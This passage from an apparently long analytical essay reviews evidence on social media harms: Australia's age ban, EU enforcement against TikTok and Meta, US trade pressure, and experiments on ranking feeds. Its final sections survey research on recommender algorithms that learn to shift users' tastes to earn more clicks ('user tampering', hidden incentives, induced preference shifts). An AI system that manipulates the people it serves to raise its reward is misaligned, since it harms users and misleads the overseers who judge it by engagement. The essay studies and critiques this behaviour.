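*Weak evidence.* Critics such as Candice Odgers doubt that social media causes enough harm to justify a ban. Three months into Australia's ban, most children reported little or no change in their well-being, but four in five were still using the restricted platforms, so the country has not yet tested what happens when a whole age group leaves. Haidt's argument could hold even if the effects on mental illness were small, since families can prefer a childhood without social media for other reasons. But a ban also affects children and parents who don't share that preference, and overriding their wishes is hard to justify without good evidence of harm.

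### European enforcement

European Union members have already agreed to regulate large platforms together. The Digital Services Act requires these platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including harm from their ranking algorithms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, leads enforcement against them and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A member country therefore cannot attract the largest companies by promising lenient enforcement.

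In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA. Its objections included infinite scrolling, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, on which the maximum fine would be about $11 billion. In July the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Meta over infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Commission*).

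In November the European Commission issued a preliminary finding about TikTok's ranking algorithm. The Commission says the For You page gives people more of whatever they watch, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, and that pressing "not interested" may not help because the algorithm prioritizes watch time over the user's request. Possible remedies include turning off watch time as a ranking criterion and giving more weight to what users say they want, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*. These changes would alter the scoring formula, a much deeper intervention than requiring a warning or a time limit. TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users have direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation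 algorithm in breach of DSA*.

All three findings were preliminary. Before the Commission can fine TikTok, the company has the right to examine the case file and reply in writing, and a board of national regulators gives its opinion. Nine months after the finding on addictive design, the wider investigation was still open. Legal procedure can explain much of that time, even if the Commission has no fear of the United States.

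### Trade pressure from the United States

The American government does object to European rules. In July 2026, US lawmakers asked President Trump to open a trade investigation into the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). They wanted him to use Section 301, an American law that lets the government impose tariffs in response to foreign trade practices it considers unfair.

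Three days later, Trump threatened to do so. According to RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026), a partisan commentary, the Commission had just fined Google €890 million, and Trump said tariffs would follow an investigation unless the EU reversed its penalties. The fine was for breaches of the Digital Markets Act, not for addictive feeds.

By the end of November, the threat had not led to tariffs. On 28 November, Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging Trump to formally open an investigation. The United States had proposed tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods on 25 November, but The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains that these were over excess manufacturing capacity. Tariffs over digital rules may still follow. The Korean broadcaster SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*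 cites a Politico report of 22 November, based on three unnamed people, that American officials were considering investigations into the digital rules of the EU, South Korea and Australia.

The Commission did not stop after the July threat, but its November finding concerned TikTok, which has a Chinese owner and which the American government has less reason to defend in Europe than Meta. The Meta case will therefore be a better test of whether the threats work. If the Commission finishes its cases against TikTok but leaves the one against Meta unresolved, it would look afraid of retaliation.

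Trade agreements provide better evidence of pressure. In November 2025, South Korea and the United States jointly promised that Korean digital laws, including platform rules, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers. American negotiators had reportedly warned several times that they might open a Section 301 investigation. According to Townhall, the EU promised in its own 2025 agreement with the United States not to introduce "network usage fees", which would make technology companies pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. These promises suggest that American pressure can limit what other governments do. However, they mostly protect American companies from charges and unequal treatment, and a rule against infinite scrolling that covered every company equally would not obviously break either promise.

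The American government doesn't always separate safety rules from charges on technology companies. On 8 September 2026, Australia published plans to let users opt out of algorithmic feeds, with fines of up to A$109.2 million for companies that don't comply. The White House grouped those fines with digital services taxes, according to *White House warns Australia over social media algorithm rules carrying A$109M fines* (Stan, 2026). Some Republicans had already called for retaliation over separate Australian charges on technology companies. Australia still said it saw no risk to its relationship with the United States, according to *Australia sees no threat to US ties after White House criticism* (Jose, 2026). A government may say that in public even if it is worried in private, but Australia had gone ahead with the plans after those calls for retaliation.

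### TikTok as a strategic asset

The US government can act firmly against a platform when it wants to. In 2024, large majorities in Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. The law barred the business, once sold, from cooperating with ByteDance on running the recommendation algorithm. Lawmakers feared that China could use TikTok to collect data on Americans or influence what they saw. ByteDance and the Chinese government deny this.

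Trump suspended enforcement on his first day back in office. In January 2026, ByteDance completed a deal to transfer control of TikTok to investors led by Oracle and the private equity firm Silver Lake. The Justice Department concluded in July that the app works independently of ByteDance, and the White House lifted its ban on TikTok from government devices in August, according to The Straits Times' *White House lifts curbs on TikTok use on US government devices*.

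Critics say the deal breaks the law that prompted it. *Trump, TikTok and Federal Devices*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, points out that ByteDance still owns the largest stake, 19.9%, and argues that the company continues to control the algorithm and source code. The Justice Department says the new owners have revised the algorithm. Kommersant's *The Information* reports that a House committee has scheduled a public round table with TikTok for 15 December to discuss possible Chinese influence over the algorithm.

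The American government fought over who would control TikTok, a valuable means of reaching the public. Neither side in the dispute is asking whether the feed is too gripping. The Justice Department describes the revisions as protection for federal information, and the law would let a TikTok with American owners be just as addictive as before. Governments that see platforms this way have a reason to be lenient with those they control and strict with those they don't, which makes it harder to agree on a common safety standard.

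### Stuck, slow or divided

Governments are slow, but there is limited evidence that a coordination problem is holding them back. Australia introduced its age limit alone, and by the end of November 2026, nearly a year later, the United States had not begun the retaliation under discussion. The complaints reported from Washington in August and September were about Australia's charges and its plans for algorithms. If the United States imposed tariffs and Australia then withdrew a rule it still wanted, the coordination explanation would look much stronger, especially if other countries dropped similar plans.

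For now, fear of retaliation probably explains more about governments' decisions on taxes, fees and competition rules than about those on age limits or addictive design. That fear gives medium-sized countries a reason to act together, as in the ten-country example, and the EU gives its members a way to do so. Governments with similar aims can also cooperate without a treaty, as American states did when they reached a joint settlement with Meta.

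Governments' differing aims are a bigger obstacle to worldwide rules. The American government wants to protect its companies abroad and control a Chinese rival at home. European governments want to protect users, but some have other interests too. According to Townhall, France's Europe minister described a fine of roughly $5 billion on Google as "a new revenue stream". A coordination failure requires an outcome that all parties would prefer, and it is not clear that one exists here. Even a global agreement on strict rules would leave the American government worse off by its own standards if it values its companies' profits more than the protection those rules would give its citizens.

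## Would the harms remain without the ranking algorithm?

Australia plans to let users opt out of algorithmic feeds, and the European Commission may make TikTok change what its ranking algorithm rewards. These measures will help only if ranking causes much of the harm. Researchers have tested this by removing or altering the algorithm for simulated and real users. The results differ by harm, and the best-known experiments could not have detected some of the most important effects.

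### A platform of simulated users

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes an artificial platform with 500 users, each played by a language model. Every user had a persona drawn from a large survey of American voters, with an age, income, religion, party and hobbies. Each run lasted 10,000 steps. At each step, the program picked one user, who could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

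Three familiar problems appeared:

- Users separated by party. About 92% of follows stayed within one political camp.
- A few users got most of the attention. The top tenth had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts.
- More partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts. This effect was weak. Partisanship explained only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers, and in one of the five runs it explained almost nothing.

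Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms". Their basic platform doesn't quite support that, because it used simple engagement ranking. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers, and the program favoured strangers' posts that already had many reposts. One of the six remedies they tried is a fairer test, because it replaced those popular posts with the newest ones.

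| Remedy | Separation by party | Concentration of attention | Extra attention for partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | No improvement | Fell sharply | Rose |
| Favour posts with few reposts | No measurable change | Fell somewhat | No measurable change |
| Show more posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Fell slightly, to about 87% of follows | Rose slightly | Fell substantially |
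| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide users' biographies | Little change | Rose slightly | Little change |

With the chronological feed, the most popular user had 56 followers on average, down from 203. Follower inequality fell from 0.83 to 0.51 on an index where 0 means everyone has the same number of followers and 1 means one user has them all. Popular posts no longer became more popular just because the program kept showing them. In this simulation, ranking caused much of the concentration of attention but not the separation by party.

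Larooij and Törnberg think the separation comes from reposting. Users discover new accounts when someone they follow reposts them, so partisan or emotional reposts also affect who gains followers. They suggest that extreme posts did better in the chronological feed because they stood out more among ordinary posts.

### How far to trust the simulation

A language model told to play a Republican may follow other Republicans more reliably than a real Republican would, since real people also follow relatives and football clubs. Larooij and Törnberg repeated the basic simulation with two other language models and saw the same patterns. The patterns are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one model, but all three models could exaggerate partisan behaviour in the same way.

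Some simulations do match human behaviour. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a study with a co-author at Meta, tested three ways of promoting verified news on 13,835 simulated users who were shown real Twitter posts. The researchers compared one of these, adding news posts to the feed, with an experiment on people. The effects were in the same direction and similar in size for a given amount of added news. But that simulation measured reactions to posts over 20 steps, while Larooij and Törnberg's claim is about how a network grows over thousands of steps, during which small errors in each decision can add up.

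Another approach is to fit a model to what real users did. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, modelled how Italians retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. In 54 of 55 months, their model described the next month's retweets better than assuming that nothing would change. They then simulated a chronological feed for everyone. In every run, this reduced segregation, the degree to which politicians and outlets form clusters, each with its own audience.

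The two models simulate different behaviour, so this result does not necessarily contradict Larooij and Törnberg's, though it looks like the opposite. Users choose whom to follow in Larooij and Törnberg's model, whereas users in Pisani and colleagues' model cannot form new ties, so a chronological feed only changes how they divide their attention among accounts they already retweet. Both results could be true if people sort themselves by party and ranking then deepens the division by steering them towards whatever similar users like. However, Pisani and colleagues partly built in their result by assuming that ranking steers people this way and removing that steering in the chronological version. Their model also tracks real changes in segregation only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61.

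### Switching ranking off and on

The largest experiment on real feeds took place during the 2020 American election, in cooperation with Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram, and moved a random group of them to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political posts and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political opinions and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

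The latest experiment on X's feed suggests that ranking can have political effects. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, chosen at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between users who switched feeds and those who kept the one they already had.

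| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | −7.4 | +0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

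All the changes in the first column were statistically significant, and none in the second were. Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in what people saw and whom they followed. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, and people who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to. As a result, even the chronological feeds of people who had switched ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

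A ranking algorithm may have caused a harm that remains after the algorithm is removed, so the removal test is weaker than it seemed. The test works better for a platform that had not yet used a ranking algorithm, such as early Facebook, which made students more depressed.

The difference between the two columns could also arise because people who choose a chronological feed are older and better educated on average, and may differ in personality. Gauthier and colleagues still saw the difference after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but they could not adjust for personality. The shift in opinions came mainly from Republicans and independents. Whether it counts as a harm depends on one's politics, but it shows that ranking can change what people think. Neither switch changed people's well-being or their hostility towards the other party.

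### Hostile posts

A chronological feed is a blunt way to study hostility because it also changes everything else in the feed. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied individual posts instead. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten the ranking algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without labels showing which set each came from.

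The tweets the algorithm picked were more emotional and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. When asked, readers did not prefer the political tweets it had picked. This is evidence against the defence that engagement ranking merely gives people the angry politics they want.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the tweets that the user said they valued most. This feed contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the user's views.

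Those readers reacted to one tweet at a time. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether a week of such posts changes how people feel. They recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four counted as hostile.

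After three days without changes, the extension spent a week pushing hostile posts down in some people's feeds and adding more hostile posts to other people's feeds. Each group had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 0 to 100 scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each shift equals about three years of the recent growth in American partisan hostility. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading their feeds, but not in the survey after the experiment. Neither group measurably changed how much it used X.

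The effects are small and imprecise. For the group that saw fewer hostile posts, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. Still, the six-month trial by Stray and colleagues also found that alternative rankings slightly reduced hostility. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that the order of posts affects how people feel about their opponents.

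The Piccardi experiment doesn't show how much hostility X's normal ranking creates, because nobody in it saw a chronological feed. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts drew more than non-political ones. X's ranking algorithm may therefore spread hostility mainly by favouring politics. Pushing hostile posts down the feed cut people's exposure to them by 91% in the experiment, which suggests that a ranking algorithm designed to do this could do more good than having no ranking at all.

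### Which values X's feed favours

Feeds can encourage more than hostility. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly posts on X express 19 basic human values, such as pleasure, achievement, caring and tolerance. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The researchers then added up the scores for the top 20 posts in each feed, giving more weight to posts near the top.

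Pleasure scored highest, with 8.9 points out of a possible 42, followed by novelty with 7.1. Values centred on the self averaged 4.1, and those centred on other people or society averaged 1.6. The researchers also gave 47 users a slider for each value to reorder their own feeds. The new order had almost nothing in common with X's, and posts about the welfare of others gained the most.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues show that people choose a different feed when given the controls, but they did not test whether people would keep using it. This finding does not establish that X's ranking algorithm is misaligned with its users. The study had no chronological feed for comparison, and X users may write more about having fun than about caring for others. The mismatch between the two orders is unsurprising, because sorting posts by almost anything that X ignores would produce one. The language model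 was also slightly less accurate than a typical human rater on three of the 19 values, including pleasure and novelty.

### The WhatsApp argument

Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, suggested when he interviewed Tristan Harris that WhatsApp could serve as a control group for the rest of social media, because it had no advertisements or recommender system. WhatsApp had bad outcomes too, so Wiblin asked whether this meant that ranking and advertising were not the problem. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible and said that it was causing mass lynchings. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, later complained that Harris had presented this as support for his own case, when it supported Wiblin's.

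Shah is right about that exchange. If false rumours on WhatsApp led to lynchings, then even the worst harms can occur without ranking. But a harm can have several causes, so the WhatsApp case does not show that ranking is harmless on platforms that use it.

WhatsApp is also a poor control group. People use it in different countries and for different purposes than they use Facebook or X, and its messages often come from relatives and friends, whom they may trust more than strangers. A fair comparison would look at the same people on the same platform with and without ranking, as Milli and colleagues did. WhatsApp also amplifies messages in its own way, by letting anyone forward a rumour to a large group, whose members can forward it again. The company chose to make this easy, and it later limited how many chats a user could forward a message to at once. WhatsApp is therefore evidence against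 blaming the algorithm for everything, but much weaker evidence against blaming the company.

Shah also argued more broadly that people who worry about recommender systems rely on plausible stories instead of data. That criticism was fair when he made it in 2021, before most of the experiments on real feeds described here.

### When everyone's feed changes

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of a platform's users and left everyone else's alone, which can hide most of the effect of ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ranked feed adds 1 point to a user's own hostility because it shows her angrier posts. Ranking also makes people write angrier posts, since those spread further, and this adds 4 points to everyone's hostility, including that of users with a chronological feed. An experiment comparing users with ranked and chronological feeds would then find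 a difference of only 1 point, even though ranking adds 5 points to the hostility of users with ranked feeds.

When everyone's feed is ranked, hostility is 55 points. If an experiment moved a few thousand people to a chronological feed, hostility would be 54 among them and 55 among the rest, so the measured effect would be 1 point. Switching ranking off for everybody would eventually lower hostility by 5 points. A larger experiment of the same kind would measure the 1-point effect more precisely but would still not detect the other 4 points.

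People who post on social media probably respond to ranking. According to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, people want attention and status, so they repeat whatever behaviour the algorithm rewards. The Polish party that turned more negative after Facebook's 2018 change did this. A user whom researchers had moved to a chronological feed would still have seen the party's posts, which would have been just as negative.

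Giving everyone a chronological feed could also turn out worse than the small experiments suggest, because politicians and publishers would have a strong reason to post constantly. In Pisani and colleagues' fitted model, an account that doubled its number of posts got less than twice the exposure under Twitter's ranking, but would get twice the exposure in a chronological feed. The model takes the supply of posts as given, so it leaves out this response as well as the fall in angry posts.

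A simulation can show how audiences change as more people switch to a chronological feed. In simulations by Pisani and colleagues, segregation fell in 86% of runs when a random 10% of users had a chronological feed, and in all runs when everyone had one. They also simulated videos that teach people to recognise manipulation, which left segregation almost unchanged. The comparison is a little unfair because the videos affected only posts from untrustworthy sources, while the chronological feed affected every post.

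To measure the full effect of ranking, researchers would have to change it for whole communities that have little contact with each other, much as Braghieri and colleagues compared whole colleges with and without Facebook. New laws may not provide that opportunity. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user, but users choose whether to use it, and Australia's plan would also leave the choice to them. If few people choose the alternative, writers will keep writing for the ranked feed.

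### What ranking adds

The concentration of attention is the harm that ranking most clearly worsens. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared algorithmic and chronological Twitter feeds for the same users at the same time and found that a few political accounts dominated the algorithmic feeds much more. Elon Musk, the platform's owner, accounted for much of the difference. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, ranking also concentrated attention, though attention remained quite unequal without it.

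Networks and ranking probably both contribute to hostility. Shah finds one explanation that doesn't involve ranking more convincing than most, which is that people now see the other side's worst behaviour picked from hundreds of millions of people rather than thousands. Ordinary sharing can surface this behaviour. But Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm added to this effect, and Facebook users who moved to a chronological feed saw less incivility.

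The case against ranking is weaker for falsehoods, which also spread on WhatsApp, where messages aren't ranked. In the 2020 experiment, people saw more content from untrustworthy sources once their feeds were chronological. But Facebook reduced false content by weakening one part of its ranking formula. Ranking can spread falsehoods or limit them, depending on what it rewards, so improving the formula looks more promising than removing it.

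Little evidence suggests that ranking by itself makes people unhappy. Early Facebook harmed students without it, and turning ranking on or off in the X experiment did not change well-being. Both findings concern adults, though. Ranking could affect teenagers quite differently if it keeps showing those who are sad more videos about sadness, as the European Commission says TikTok's feed does.

Ranking increases the time people spend on social media, but most of the use continued when people moved to a chronological feed in 2020. Nobody has measured whether the extra time from ranking is the time people regret.

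## Does a ranking algorithm pursue goals of its own?

In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's ranking algorithm shifted some users' political opinions. This shift may have been a side effect of choosing posts that people were likely to engage with. Stuart Russell worries that an algorithm could learn to change people because the change makes them click more. A formal definition of agency helps distinguish these possibilities.

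### A test for agency

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if it would change its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into what it does, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent by this test, because it would charge something else if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

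Their main example is a mouse standing on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the floor is icy, so the mouse slides the wrong way on a quarter of its moves. The mouse learns to aim right. It would learn to aim left if the cheese were usually on the left. It would also do so if the ice usually carried it the wrong way, since aiming left would then usually take it right.

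The same method can show what the mouse's goal is. When its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. In a feed, clicks would correspond to the cheese and the user's tastes to the mouse's position. Russell worries that a ranking algorithm might treat those tastes as a means to clicks.

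The system must have a chance to learn about the change. An installed thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most machine-learned systems the same way. A trained policy that no longer updates is not an agent by this test, though the training process that produced it can be.

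The answer therefore depends on what counts as part of the algorithm. The software that selects each post is usually not an agent, but the software and its training process together may be. Engineers choose how to train the software, so a broad enough definition also includes the company.

### A two-post example

Suppose that a ranking algorithm picks two posts, one after the other, for a left-wing user. She clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. But a right-wing post annoys her so much that she would then click on 75% of left-wing posts. (The numbers are invented.)

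| Posts shown | Chance of first click | Chance of second click | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Right, then left | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Left, then right | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Right, then right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

An algorithm that maximises only the chance of the next click shows the user two left-wing posts, for an expected 0.80 clicks. An algorithm that maximises total clicks first shows her the post she likes less, because seeing it makes her more likely to click afterwards.

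Now suppose right-wing posts had no effect on her tastes. Showing one first would yield only 0.50 clicks, so the algorithm that maximises the total would switch to two left-wing posts. The next-click algorithm would show the same posts as before, so only the algorithm that maximises the total was choosing a post for its effect on her tastes.

Changing her gains the algorithm just 0.05 clicks in this example, but the incentive grows with the number of posts. Starting with a right-wing post loses 0.30 clicks. If only one post follows, her chance of clicking it has to rise by more than 30 percentage points to make up the loss. If 29 follow, a rise of just over 1 point for each is enough. An algorithm that looks further ahead can therefore benefit from much smaller changes in people.

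Engineers set a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of later clicks. In the two-post example, changing the user raises the total value of clicks only if this factor is above about 0.86.

### Algorithms that consider only the next click

The standard scoring method, which predicts a user's reaction to each post and sorts the posts accordingly, works like the next-click algorithm. Its training process passes the test for clicks. If people stopped clicking on dog videos, the retrained algorithm would show fewer of them. But it fails the test for tastes, because the score doesn't include a post's effect on what the user will want next month.

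Retraining complicates this, because companies train their algorithms on behaviour that earlier rankings have influenced. Suppose the next-click algorithm happens to show our left-wing user a right-wing post. She starts clicking on more left-wing posts, those clicks enter the training data, and the algorithm ranks such posts even higher for her. Its later rankings would have been different if the right-wing post had affected her differently, so the algorithm might seem to pass the test for tastes as well.

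*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, discusses a similar problem. Its co-author Tom Everitt had earlier proposed, with other colleagues, rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the real person. But developers commonly build such models from past behaviour, which already reflects how posts change people. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the recommender could then still adapt to its influence on users, which they interpret as influencing users in a goal-directed way.

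A ranking algorithm that considers only the next click does not seem to have the goal of changing users' tastes. It adapts to changes in those tastes but never gives up a likely click in order to cause them. It can still do damage, because repeatedly showing people more of what they last reacted to may change their tastes a great deal. But if the same posts had shifted their tastes in another direction, the algorithm would have adapted to that change too.

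### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that a learner can behave as if it were planning ahead even when its designers meant it to consider only the present. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, for instance by changing its users.

They say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the algorithm's performance. The incentive is revealed if the algorithm would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. An algorithm pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. In the two-post example, the incentive to annoy the user is present for any algorithm that engineers judge by total clicks, but it stays hidden from one that learns only from the next click.

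To find out what reveals such incentives, Krueger and colleagues built a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past. In each round it cooperates or defects. Defecting raises its current reward by 0.5 but lowers its next reward by 1, so always cooperating earns 0 per round and always defecting earns −0.5. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current reward, which should make it defect every time. Cooperation is the unwanted behavior here because it represents changing the environment now to benefit later.

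A basic learner defected, as intended. The researchers then used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. None of them was looking ahead, but those that happened to cooperate earned more and so were copied more often.

Even without selection, a standard algorithm called Q-learning, also set to ignore the future, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last choice, so it attributed rewards from its previous cooperation to its current cooperation.

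The researchers also simulated a news feed in which seeing an article increases a user's interest in similar ones, and people who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but changed users' interests faster and further. Interests drifted with ordinary training too, because the researchers had built that effect into the simulation. The experiment shows that a training method can strengthen the drift, but it doesn't measure how strong the drift is in real life.

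Social media companies also select among algorithms when they test versions on separate groups of users and keep the one that performs best. A version that made its users easier to please during the test would score higher, even if it predicted only the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not study this, and the selection pressure is probably weak in tests that last one or two weeks and compare a few similar versions. Still, this kind of selection can't be ruled out just because an algorithm predicts only immediate reactions.

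One proposed way to remove a learner's incentive to change its environment is to constantly move learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefits from changes it has made. This worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but not in a simulated news feed.

### Tampering in a simulated feed

Reinforcement learning can make the incentive to change users much more direct. The algorithm learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. If the reward is engagement over many posts, the algorithm can learn to change users in ways that increase their later engagement.

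*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) calls this "user tampering" and defines it in two steps. Tampering is learnable if the recommender can affect a user's preferences and doing so would increase its expected reward. A recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This is the comparison in the two-post example.

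A recommender can influence users' preferences without measuring them directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about university politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their click records are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about national politics. Hidden interests like hers affect future clicks, and recommendations can in turn affect those interests.

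In the simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 articles, choosing each one from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It tracked only how many articles it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked on. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Each time users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

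The recommender used Q-learning, this time with future clicks included. It learned a strategy with three stages for left-wing users:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although users rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles to users who were now more eager to click on them.

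The algorithm did the reverse with right-wing users. It used neither strategy on centrists, because no content it showed them would change their tastes. It also applied these strategies to simulated users that were not part of its training.

This is a clear example of an algorithm choosing posts because they change people. But Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that opposing views polarise users, and they acknowledge that it greatly simplifies the underlying research. They also chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the best strategy, so it would learn to tamper if tampering earned more reward. The more complex versions that suit large platforms lack that guarantee and might settle on a harmless strategy.

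Tampering also brought little extra reward. A crude strategy that chose sources at random for the first third of the session, then used only the one with the best click rate, earned a similar amount. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the recommender kept learning to tamper even though a safer strategy would have done about as well. It is also somewhat encouraging, because a company in that position could forbid tampering without losing much reward. The comparison is imperfect, though, because random choices also polarise some users by accident.

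### Estimating and penalising changes in taste

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) proposes a way to estimate how a recommender might change what people want before it is released.

One method trains a model on records of what past recommenders offered and what users chose. The model learns to infer each user's tastes and how they change, then predicts how those tastes would develop under a new recommender. This requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, because nobody can observe tastes directly.

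Deciding which changes are bad is harder. People's tastes also change for good reasons, such as learning something, so a recommender that froze them would serve users poorly. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points that they consider fairly safe, without trying to define a good change. These are the tastes a user started with and the tastes she would have developed with random recommendations. A recommender raises concern if its posts appeal to her current tastes but would not have appealed to her under either reference point.

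They tested this on simulated users whose choices became more predictable in certain regions of taste, so the recommender could earn more reward by moving them there. The table shows the total value of the posts chosen over a session, judged by different tastes. "Short-sighted" recommenders maximised immediate reward, while "far-sighted" ones used reinforcement learning to maximise reward over time. The penalty added reward for posts that also had value under the two reference points.

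| Recommender | Judged by current tastes | Judged by original tastes | Judged by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender gets the most engagement, and its users like what they see. But the same posts have slightly negative value when judged by the tastes those users started with. This recommender would look like the best of the four if engagement were the only measure.

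The short-sighted recommender also moved its users, though less. Avoiding long-run planning therefore reduces the problem without eliminating it.

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the penalty reduced the far-sighted recommender's engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which was 8% below the ordinary short-sighted recommender's. The researchers describe this loss as slight, but it would be significant to a company whose managers celebrate gains of 0.01%. The loss in a real feed could be much smaller or larger, because they designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement.

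The method still worked when the researchers had to estimate tastes from behaviour. The estimates overstated the combined score of the far-sighted recommender without a penalty, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, but still put the penalised version well ahead. Real people would be harder to model, partly because their tastes also depend on beliefs about the world, which the simulated users did not have.

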